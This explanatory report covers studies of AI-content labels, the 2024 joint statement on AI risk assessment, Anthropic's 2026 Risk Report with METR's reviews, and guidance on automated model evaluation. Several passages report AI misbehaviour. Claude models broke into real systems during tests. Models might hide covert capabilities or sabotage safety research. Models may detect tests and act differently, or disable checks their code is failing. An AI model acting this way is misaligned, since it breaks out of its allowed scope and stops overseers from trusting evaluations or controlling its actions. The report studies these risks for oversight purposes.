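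*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reported that 58% of AI content on TikTok had no label in one round of data collection and 41% had none in the next. Rijsbosch and colleagues think labelling has improved since the earlier audits, partly because platforms apply more labels themselves instead of relying on creators. But some labels are still hard to see, and 40% of the labels they found on Instagram appeared only in the post's description.

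### What do labels do to belief and sharing?

Labels slightly reduce belief in misleading AI images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post containing such an image, with or without a label. In two experiments, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27.

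The effect on sharing was weaker. Labels as a whole lowered people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, but the plain "AI-generated" label made little difference. People's real behaviour may differ from what they said.

All the posts in that study were misleading, so it could not show whether labels made people better judges or just more suspicious. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images.

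As intended, labels helped people reject false claims with AI images slightly more often, 84.9% of the time compared with 82.1% without labels. But people who saw labels also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made images. Their overall score for telling true claims from false ones was 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels, on a scale where 0 means guessing. This difference is tiny and only just statistically significant. People seem to have read the label as a judgment about whether the claim was true, when it only described how the image was made.

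Larger and more varied studies had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. In China, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang showed 433 people posts about food safety and disease, styled like those on the social network Weibo. Labels reduced trust in the true posts and increased it in the false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*.

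Labels may also change how people judge a text without changing their views on its subject. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made British adults consider an article less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies. Telling them that AI had written a message did not significantly change how persuasive it was. Labels will therefore probably do little to protect voters from AI-written propaganda.

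### Do labels make unlabelled content more credible?

Labelling only some AI images makes unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 12 posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six of the posts had AI images. Some participants saw labels on three of those six, and others saw no labels. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.057. A larger study of political news posts also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

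Whether this matters depends on how many fakes platforms miss. On a scale from 0 to 100, the "AI-generated" label made a fake seem 9.1 points less authentic, while seeing labels made unlabelled pictures seem 1.9 points more authentic. If platforms label a share p of all fakes, the average fake becomes less credible only if

9.1p > 1.9(1 − p)

Labels would do more good than harm only if p, the share of deepfakes that platforms label, is above about 17%. Platforms labelled 33% of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their searches on risky subjects, which is above that threshold. At Instagram's March 2026 rate of 14%, labels would do slightly more harm than good.

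The threshold is only a rough guide. The increase was larger for genuine photos, where extra trust does no harm, than for unlabelled AI images. For the AI images alone, the increase was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance and would lower the threshold to about 11%. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and a quarter of the posts they saw had labels. People who rarely see labels may draw no conclusion when one is missing.

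### Can a fake do damage after people know it is fake?

Labels are less useful if fakes still influence people who know they are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments in *Seeing is Believing*. Their videos, which they explicitly identified as fake, showed people confessing to crimes or moral offences. Many participants, including some who believed the warning, still relied on a video when judging the person's guilt, according to OwnYourAI's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The samples were fairly small, at 175, 275 and 223 people.

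*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

Deepfakes are not necessarily more dangerous than older forms of deception. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers gave 443 people false stories about political scandals as homemade deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. The videos planted false memories and in some cases cut stated voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories.

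That result seems to conflict with the experiments on known fakes, but the studies differ in timing and method. An explanation from a researcher is also much more thorough than a short label that someone scrolls past.

### Do fakes help people dismiss real evidence?

If people know that videos can be faked, someone caught on a real video can claim that it is fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. The claim doesn't need to convince everyone, because doubt may be enough to delay an investigation or keep supporters loyal. People can also reject real footage without a liar prompting them. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a real video of him conceding the presidential election was a deepfake.

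The human rights organisation WITNESS wrote in its report on a July 2026 meeting in Geneva that people dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and that such denial has become a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. WITNESS works directly with people who film abuses, so it is well placed to notice the problem. But it gave no figures, and because it helps to verify disputed videos, it sees more disputes than most people do. Governments also denied atrocities long before AI, and some of those who now call a video fake would otherwise have found another excuse.

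Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two experiments in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of the videos they saw, whether or not the videos were fake. Public campaigns about deepfakes could therefore make it easier to dismiss real evidence. However, the experiments only measured doubt about particular videos and did not test whether this doubt helped anyone escape punishment.

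The larger fear is that synthetic content will reduce trust in institutions and in information generally. The label experiments can't show whether this will happen, because they measure reactions to a few posts in a single sitting. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years and separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects trust, such as political scandals and changes in the news business.

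### Evidence and risks outside the Global North

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe. The Chinese experiment is an exception, but it covered only science posts on one type of platform. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the term "AI-generated" had fairly neutral associations in the United States, Mexico and Brazil, which suggests that the wording, at least, may work in several countries. The study doesn't show whether labels would help people in Kenya, for example, recognise a false video about an election.

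*Can We Trust AI Labels?*, a commentary from the African journalism centre DAIDAC, warns that wrong labels can cast doubt on genuine work and that repeated mistakes could weaken confidence in digital content more broadly. In the Höltervennhoff study, people kept relying on labels even when a third of the posts they saw had the wrong label status, which gives some reason to worry. An independent reporter is less likely than a large broadcaster to persuade an audience that a label is wrong.

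The alternative is to prove that real footage is real, but this could put the people who make it at risk. In July 2026 WITNESS published a report on how governments and others could misuse the C2PA system of signed records. The edit histories, certificates and identity claims in those records could expose the person behind a video. Journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among those most at risk. About 30 experts reviewed the report, which sets out seven scenarios of possible misuse. The scenarios do not show how often such misuse happens. WITNESS still regards the records as necessary, and wants rules to protect the people who make them in place before the system becomes widespread.

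## What does the joint statement on risk assessment say?

In its joint statement of 20 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes says that an assessment of an advanced AI system should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The members set no limit on risk and assigned no duties, so assessors can follow the statement and still make very different choices. In 2026, for example, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of its own models. Reviewers at METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out a serious problem.

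### A technical text without obligations

The European Commission called the statement a technical document and hoped it would give the members a shared basis for their work. Most of the recommendations say what assessors "should" do, but some are weaker. For example, risk tolerance, the level of risk set in advance as acceptable, "can" be part of an assessment. The members also wrote that they "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments". This flexibility also covers trade-offs between risks and benefits, so two institutes could both follow the statement and agree on a model's dangers, but disagree on whether its benefits outweigh them.

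The statement sets no threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable and has no list of risks to assess. It also has no deadline and leaves open whether the developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator should do the assessment. The members left the details to later guidance, and the EU has since set firmer expectations for developers in a code of practice.

The members name five earlier initiatives as sources. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. The Seoul Statement of Intent added a promise to cooperate on safety science. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thought the Seoul text would help institutes share findings, but still saw a need for consistent metrics and criteria for evaluating risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has general principles on managing risk throughout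 an AI system's life, and the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks and publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. The joint statement adds a common description of a good assessment, which government offices in ten jurisdictions endorsed. It is looser than the companies' commitments because those had named signatories and a deadline.

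### Actionable: from a type of harm to a decision

An assessment is actionable if its result helps someone decide what to do. The members describe the parts of a chain leading from a type of harm to a safeguard. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company wants to release a voice-cloning app.

1. **Choose a risk domain**, meaning a type of harm to assess. The company chooses telephone fraud. The members suggest setting priorities by how severe and likely a harm is and how well society could cope with it.
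2. **Set a risk tolerance.** The company will accept losses to victims of up to $2 million a year. Above that, it will make users prove that they have permission to clone a voice.
3. **Estimate the risk.** The company expects criminals to make 10,000 attempts a year, of which 4% succeed, with an average loss of $3,000. The estimate is 10,000 × 0.04 × $3,000 = $1.2 million.
4. **Compare.** The estimate is $0.8 million below the tolerance.
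5. **Act.** The company releases the app without the permission check.

The decision is much harder if the company accounts for its uncertainty. There might be 5,000 to 20,000 attempts, with 2% to 8% succeeding. The lowest estimate is then 5,000 × 0.02 × $3,000 = $0.3 million, and the highest is 20,000 × 0.08 × $3,000 = $4.8 million. The tolerance of $2 million lies between them.

Suppose the company puts the chance of losses above $2 million at 20%. It can release the app as planned if it goes by its best estimate, but it has to add the permission check if it wants to be 95% sure of staying within the tolerance. If the check stops 60% of attempts, even the highest estimate falls from $4.8 million to $1.92 million. The same evidence supports either decision because the members did not say how sure an assessor should be. This is a serious gap, since most estimates of AI risk are at least as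 uncertain as this one.

The members also suggest describing scenarios in which a system would reach the tolerance. In the example, the system would reach it after about 16,700 attempts if 4% succeeded. The company could ask banks to report attempts after the release and add the check if the number approached 16,700.

The members wanted a range of people to help define the risk domains, but they also did not say who should set the tolerance. The company could have chosen $20 million and justified skipping the permission check. An assessment would clearly fail this aspect if it called the fraud risk "moderate" and the rating did not affect any decision. It would also be of little use if the company chose its tolerance after seeing the estimate.

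### Transparent, comprehensive and multistakeholder

The members wanted assessors to be open about their methods and results "to the greatest extent possible". But they accepted that safety, privacy and commercial interests may justify withholding some information, and they left that judgement to the assessor. For example, an institute would be sensible to withhold the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A company that published only "our model passed all its safety tests" would not meet this standard, because readers could not tell what it had tested or what counted as a pass.

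A comprehensive assessment connects what a model can do with harm to people. Assessors should use several methods, consider what happens when many people adopt a system, and make estimates that are "evidence-based, falsifiable and balanced". A claim is falsifiable if evidence could prove it wrong. For example, "criminals will use this app for fewer than 20,000 fraud attempts in its first year" is falsifiable, but "this app could contribute to fraud" hardly is. A balanced estimate includes the good that AI might do, such as helping to meet the United Nations' development goals.

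The assessor decides how many harms to cover and how far to follow their effects. xAI's privacy assessment of Grok was too narrow because it covered only occasional misuse.

Multistakeholder means that people from different fields and parts of society help carry out the assessment and interpret the results. Computer scientists should work with experts on the harm in question, and assessors should consider the views of companies, civil society, academics and governments. The members also mention people the system may directly affect. For the voice-cloning app, these could be pensioners who have received scam calls. Engineers working alone might conclude that the imitation is too poor to fool anyone, even though a poor imitation is often convincing when the voice sounds frightened and the phone line is bad.

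The members did not say whom an assessor has to consult, when, or what to do if those people disagree with the result. A company could hold one workshop after finishing its assessment, change nothing, and say that it had considered everyone's views.

### Iterative and reproducible

An iterative assessment starts before a system's release, continues at regular intervals and takes account of what happens in use. The members were thinking of misuse, unexpected interactions with other systems, and flaws that appear only when developers build a model into products. They set no interval, so a yearly assessment would count as regular even if the developer updated the model every month, though it would be mostly out of date. Assessing the voice-cloning app once and then letting it make live phone calls without another assessment would clearly not be iterative.

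A reproducible assessment is one that independent evaluators can repeat and check. The Network's first joint test is a good argument for reproducibility, because Singapore and the United States could hardly have explained the gap between their scores without a record of their settings.

The members had good reason to write "to the extent possible" again. Two teams that run the same mathematics test can expect nearly the same score, but they may disagree about how many criminals will use an app even after reading the same evidence. An assessor making that kind of judgement can do no more than record the evidence and the reasoning. An assessment that said only "our experts consider the risk acceptable" would fail, because nobody could find out where the experts had gone wrong.

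### Where the aspects conflict

Openness conflicts with protecting sensitive information, especially when assessments must be reproducible, because people need more detail to repeat a test than to understand it. If an institute publishes prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, another laboratory can confirm the finding, but criminals can also use the prompts. One compromise is to give a few trusted evaluators the full assessment and everyone else a redacted version. The public then has to rely on those evaluators and on the terms under which they work.

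The members recommend covering a broad range of harms and also allow assessors to set priorities, but they give no advice on how to balance the two. Assessing more risks leaves less time for each. Ten people with 30 working days have 300 person-days, or 100 for each of three risk domains but only 20 for each of 15. A reasonable approach would be to look quickly at all 15 and then study the worst three thoroughly.

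Wide consultation takes time, and developers release models quickly. If a company releases a new model every two months, a 60-day consultation on one model ends about when the next one appears. Assessors could avoid some of the delay by consulting people in advance on risk domains and tolerances, which change more slowly than models.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good test of the six aspects, although the company wrote it under its own safety policy. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It mainly covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model reasons or acts in ways that a reasonable person who understood the situation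 would object to. Anthropic was concerned with catastrophic results, which could follow if, for instance, a model secretly sabotaged safety research.

Anthropic divided the main part of this risk into three kinds of misalignment. One is misalignment that the company already knows about. The other two are unknown, and they differ in whether the problem appears across many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic reasoned that

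risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this equation but doubts it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone could measure its quantities. Anthropic rated its claims mostly in words. For example, it called unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and thought safeguards were "somewhat likely" to reduce any harm from it. Multiplying such phrases does not produce a figure to compare with a tolerance. These ratings are also hard to falsify, since a single catastrophe would be compatible with "unlikely".

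Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. If the claim is true, finding no sabotage is good evidence that there was none. But a model that could hide its actions might also hide this ability during a test. Anthropic listed that possibility among the limitations and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did.

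Outsiders could check this reasoning, and Mowshowitz did so claim by claim. He thought the central conclusions were probably right for existing models but found several arguments weak. For instance, Anthropic listed eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argued that the list was sufficient, but Mowshowitz disagreed because it could not include dangers nobody had thought of. He also found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the main subjects.

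Other claims rested on evidence internal to Anthropic. For example, the company argued that its particular training methods were unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment, which Mowshowitz wrote was hard for an outsider to evaluate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

### What did METR conclude?

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could examine evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they did not repeat the company's tests. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions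 in response to the company's comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and on Anthropic's alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The examples Anthropic had withheld also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

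This matters for transparency because readers of the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The review also shows that an assessment can reach a correct conclusion without being a good assessment. If the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, Anthropic will need a different argument once the models improve.

METR (2026) had already written in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Outside reviewers had therefore questioned the company's evidence in two successive rounds.

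They are specialists in AI, though, and the members had also wanted assessors to listen to civil society and the people affected. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to act as a check. Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The reviews are fairly good evidence against the worry about independence, since METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. They don't resolve the concern about authority, because METR could criticise the company but not make it change anything.

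Anthropic has since offered better terms. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk.

### An estimate close to the threshold

Anthropic's section on automated research contains a real version of the problem in the invented example. The company had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In public, it wrote that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low,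 but considered it plausible that the true value was above two.

METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

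The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best tests of research tasks had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The remaining measures could give conflicting results. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of its predecessor, Mythos 5, on a general index. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An assessor who looked only at the general index would be much less worried than one who looked only at the second test.

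METR had more access for this part of its work, but it could publish less of what it found. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see roughly what was missing, but they had to rely on METR's account of it. METR was itself unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

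### What repeated checks turned up

Anthropic's assessments were iterative in that the company published one in February and another in August, raising its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". But in its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called the corresponding threat "sabotage", and it reworded two of its risk thresholds before August. When definitions change between assessments, readers cannot easily tell how much of a new rating reflects a change in the risk.

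Repeated assessment did uncover errors. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The correction counts in favour of regular assessment, but it also means that the company had been assessing this risk on a false assumption about its safeguards.

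Outside review helped reveal a second error. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Anthropic had found these incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 test transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

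The incidents weaken Anthropic's argument in the risk report that it would probably notice if its models were causing harm. Mowshowitz points out that the company missed the first three until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The later search is more reassuring because it was much larger and found the same four incidents. Still, Anthropic ran both searches itself, and an outsider would need the transcripts to reproduce the result.

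The reviews also lagged behind model releases. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after the end of the period it covered, and its review of the research section after 113 days. Anyone using these reviews to make decisions about Anthropic's newest model would have been reading about older models.

### Are the principles too general to constrain anyone?

Critics can fairly argue that almost any serious assessment would pass. For example, the members allowed assessors to consider both safety and commercial interests before disclosing information, and Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence fits under both. Nobody could show from the joint statement that the company had withheld too much.

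More specific rules do not always bind companies either. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change, saying the company needed flexibility. If a developer can revise its own detailed policy, six general qualities endorsed by governments will do little to restrain it.

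The reply is that people need a common vocabulary before they can agree on rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. The members knew even less in 2024, and a numerical threshold chosen then might well have been wrong. Even without agreed rules, shared terms can help two institutes that disagree about releasing a model work out whether they differ in their estimates of the risk or in their tolerance for it.

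This is a good reason to leave out thresholds, but not to leave out simple procedural rules. The members could have recommended that assessors decide how much risk they will tolerate before estimating it, give a range as well as a best guess, and list what they have withheld and whether their conclusions depend on it. None of this requires settled science. METR did the last of these in November, even though Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence.

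Cotra's argument also supports more disclosure than the members asked for. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence consists of judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. If she is right, governments should press companies to publish their evidence without waiting for an agreed vocabulary, because researchers need that evidence to work out which terms and measures are any good.

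## What has the Network done on risk assessment since the statement?

Since November 2024 the Network has published a good deal on testing AI models but very little on assessing their risks. Its members agreed on eight points of good testing practice in February 2026 and finished a guide for outside evaluators that July. The public accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings do not mention the members' planned roadmap for risk assessment or any joint assessment by several institutes. The members have left open whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

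### From Paris to Vancouver

Members had planned to draw up the roadmap before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Network brought its second joint test to the summit but appears to have published nothing on risk assessment.

The July 2025 meeting in Vancouver also produced a joint test, this time of AI agents. The EU AI Office, which had coordinated the joint statement, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

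The members may have written a roadmap and kept it private. It seems more likely that they let the plan drop and worked on testing, where they were making progress. Two institutes can give a model the same questions and compare scores without agreeing on anything else. To assess the model's risks together, they would have to agree on which harms matter most and how much risk is too much, and the joint statement left such decisions to each member.

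### Why did the Network change its name?

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, with the American institute, CAISI, as host. The Network changed its name there from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator.

The UK government presented this as a "re-focus" that reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. The American government also describes the Network's purpose as measurement. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would use the discussions to argue for US interests and for "gold-standard measurement science". On this view, the members chose the work that ten governments with different politics could do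 together. The American record supports this view, since the United States had stayed out of the research agenda and the test of AI agents but hosted the San Diego meeting and endorsed its outcome.

The name change can also look like a retreat from safety. No member government describes it that way, so this reading relies on comparing the texts. In their 2024 mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described their offices as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety" and "minimize harm". When the UK government announced the new name, it used the word "safety" only to give the old one, and it wrote about public trust, jobs and business opportunities without mentioning risk. Some members had also blocked a new name in Vancouver, so at least a few had been reluctant to drop the old one.

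The Network's public work on risk assessment stopped after the joint statement, more than a year before the name change, so any retreat from that work began before the Network was renamed. The new name fairly described what the members were already doing. It could reflect both a retreat from risk assessment and a focus on the measurement that serious risk assessment needs, since governments that could not agree on how much risk to accept had a good reason to concentrate on measurement.

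### What did the members agree on in February 2026?

The eight points that UK AISI published in February came from the San Diego workshops. They cover model testing, while the joint statement covers risk assessment as a whole. The two lists still overlap a good deal.

| Subject | Joint statement, November 2024 | Points of agreement, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result should help someone decide what to do | Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they begin |
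| Openness | Share methods and results as far as possible | Report methods, choices and reasons, and describe each evaluation separately |
| Repeatability | Independent evaluators should be able to repeat and check the work | Others should in principle be able to repeat the work |
| Link to the real world | Connect what a model can do with harm to people | Make test conditions realistic, and justify any claims about real-world effects |
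| Uncertainty | No advice on how sure an assessor should be | Include estimates of uncertainty |
| Capability elicitation | Not one of the six aspects | Test best-case performance or expected use, depending on the purpose |
| Quality checks | Not one of the six aspects | Look for errors, for example by reading transcripts |
| Languages and cultures | Not one of the six aspects | Consider how performance and safeguards differ between them |
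| People outside the institutes | Consult a range of experts and groups | Make the main findings clear to non-specialists |
| Repetition over time | Start before release and continue at regular intervals | Not included |
| Risk tolerance | Can be part of an assessment | Not included |

The 2026 points keep the joint statement's emphasis on openness and repeatability almost unchanged. The additions are mostly technical and fill gaps in the statement. For example, an assessor who follows the 2026 points has to say how uncertain a score is, which the joint statement never clearly required.

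The 2026 list leaves out risk tolerance, regular reassessment and wide consultation. This is partly because testing is narrower than risk assessment, and scoring a test does not require wide consultation. But the role the members wanted for outsiders also changed, from helping to choose which harms to assess in 2024 to being able to understand the results in 2026. The members have not withdrawn the joint statement, but they have published no guidance on the parts missing from the 2026 list.

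The later list clearly shows American influence. NIST wrote that the members' agreement reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Two weeks before the list appeared, CAISI had released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on tests that software can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

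### How to run an automated evaluation

In July 2026, around the time of the Seoul meeting, the members completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models for governments or businesses. The guide refers readers to the NIST draft at almost every step. It covers existing tests that software or another AI model can mark, and does not explain how to build new ones.

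Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into computers.

**The evaluator defines the purpose and the construct.** The construct is the particular ability that the test should measure. For example, "finding the security flaw in a short program" is precise enough to test, while "hacking" is too vague. The narrower definition also excludes writing an attack or getting past a live defence. The evaluator then has to check construct validity, which is whether the questions measure the chosen ability. NIST gives the example of people who claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only how often it answered maths problems correctly.

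To choose a benchmark, the members suggest surveying public ones, many of which come ready to use in software such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The evaluator should read some of the questions and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score will be too high. Human experts' scores help show whether a result such as 10% is poor or impressive.

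Software can mark a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended answer usually needs a human or an AI judge. An AI judge should work from detailed criteria, and people should check a representative sample of its marks. The members warn that evaluators who want automatic marking will tend to measure whatever is easy to mark. The warning also applies to the Network, because it began its own guidance with the kind of test that is easiest to standardise.

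**Capability elicitation** means adjusting prompts and settings so that a test shows what the model can do at the level the evaluator cares about. A model may do badly because it misunderstood the instructions or had too little time to reason. For a fair comparison, evaluators should mark every model the same way, but they may use different prompts, since a prompt that suits one model can work poorly for another.

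The evaluator tries a few questions to catch mistakes before running the full test. The log should include every input and output, the exact model version, the company serving the model, the settings and the version of the code.

The members recommend debugging evaluations, since a model's score can be misleading. A model might find the answers online or disable a check that its program is failing. It may refuse some questions, so a low score reflects its safeguards rather than its ability. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The members want evaluators to report any sign of test awareness in the model's written reasoning, but add that a model can be aware of a test without writing anything about it. They recommend reading transcripts and, when there are too many, using AI to search them and having people check a sample of the results.

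Evaluators also have to choose how to combine repeated attempts. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of flaw in 30% of attempts and gets five independent attempts at each program. Its average score is 30%. If one success in five counts as a pass, its score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it needs at least three successes, its score is 16%. A criminal who can easily tell whether an attack has worked will care about the 83%, while a company that wants a reliable tool for checking its own code should probably look at the 30% or the 16%.

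### What happens to a test of 200 questions?

The members say that adjusting a test on the same questions that produce the final score is among the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. To avoid it, they recommend splitting the questions into three sets with no overlap. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions is for trying things out by hand. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, is for comparing prompts and settings. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, is for the final score, and evaluators should not look at it until they have finished tuning.

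With 200 questions, the evaluator could put 5 in the exploratory set, 150 in the tuning set and 45 in the evaluation set.

The benefit is easy to see if the evaluator tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true score of 80%. On 150 questions, luck moves a score up or down by a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 3.3 percentage points

If luck affects each prompt separately, the best of the 20 will score about 86% on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability by about six points. The same prompt will score 80% on average on the 45 untouched questions, because they were not used to select it.

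The recommended split makes the score less precise. If the model gets 36 of the 45 questions right, its score is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. On all 200 questions, the margin would be less than 6 points. In this example, the split removes an error of six points but adds about as much to the margin.

A different split would often be better. The members say in a footnote that their percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its share of the total. An evaluator with only a few prompts to compare could tune on 50 questions and keep 145 for the final score. This would bring the margin down to 6.5 points, much smaller than the margin from following the main text's percentages.

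The members also suggest using the exploratory set to check that scores roughly match published ones, because companies sometimes serve a model in a faulty or cut-down form. This check works badly with so few questions. If a fault cuts a model's true score from 90% to 70%, the faulty version will still get at least four out of five questions right 53% of the time. The tuning set would be much better for finding such faults.

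### From a test score to a decision about risk

Suppose the evaluator does everything well and the model scores 80% at finding security flaws. Someone still has to decide whether to release it. The guide is of little help with that, because its authors left out the interpretation of results and most of the other tests that such a decision would need:

- Human uplift studies compare what people can do with a model and without it. They would show whether criminals do more damage with the model than with an internet search.
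- Safeguard tests would show whether the released version refuses to help them.
- Tests of AI agents would show whether the model can carry out an attack over many steps by itself.
- Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as attacking a system that it was only told to inspect.
- Expert assessments would show whether it works at the level of a professional.
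- Open-world evaluations, a new field, are also outside the scope.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 amateurs try to break into small firms each year and 2% succeed without AI. If the model raises their success rate to 2.1%, it causes one extra break-in a year. If it raises the rate to 10%, it causes 80. A model that scores 80% on the test could have either effect, so the score alone is not enough to estimate the harm. Even someone who knew the true number would need a risk tolerance to decide whether it was too high.

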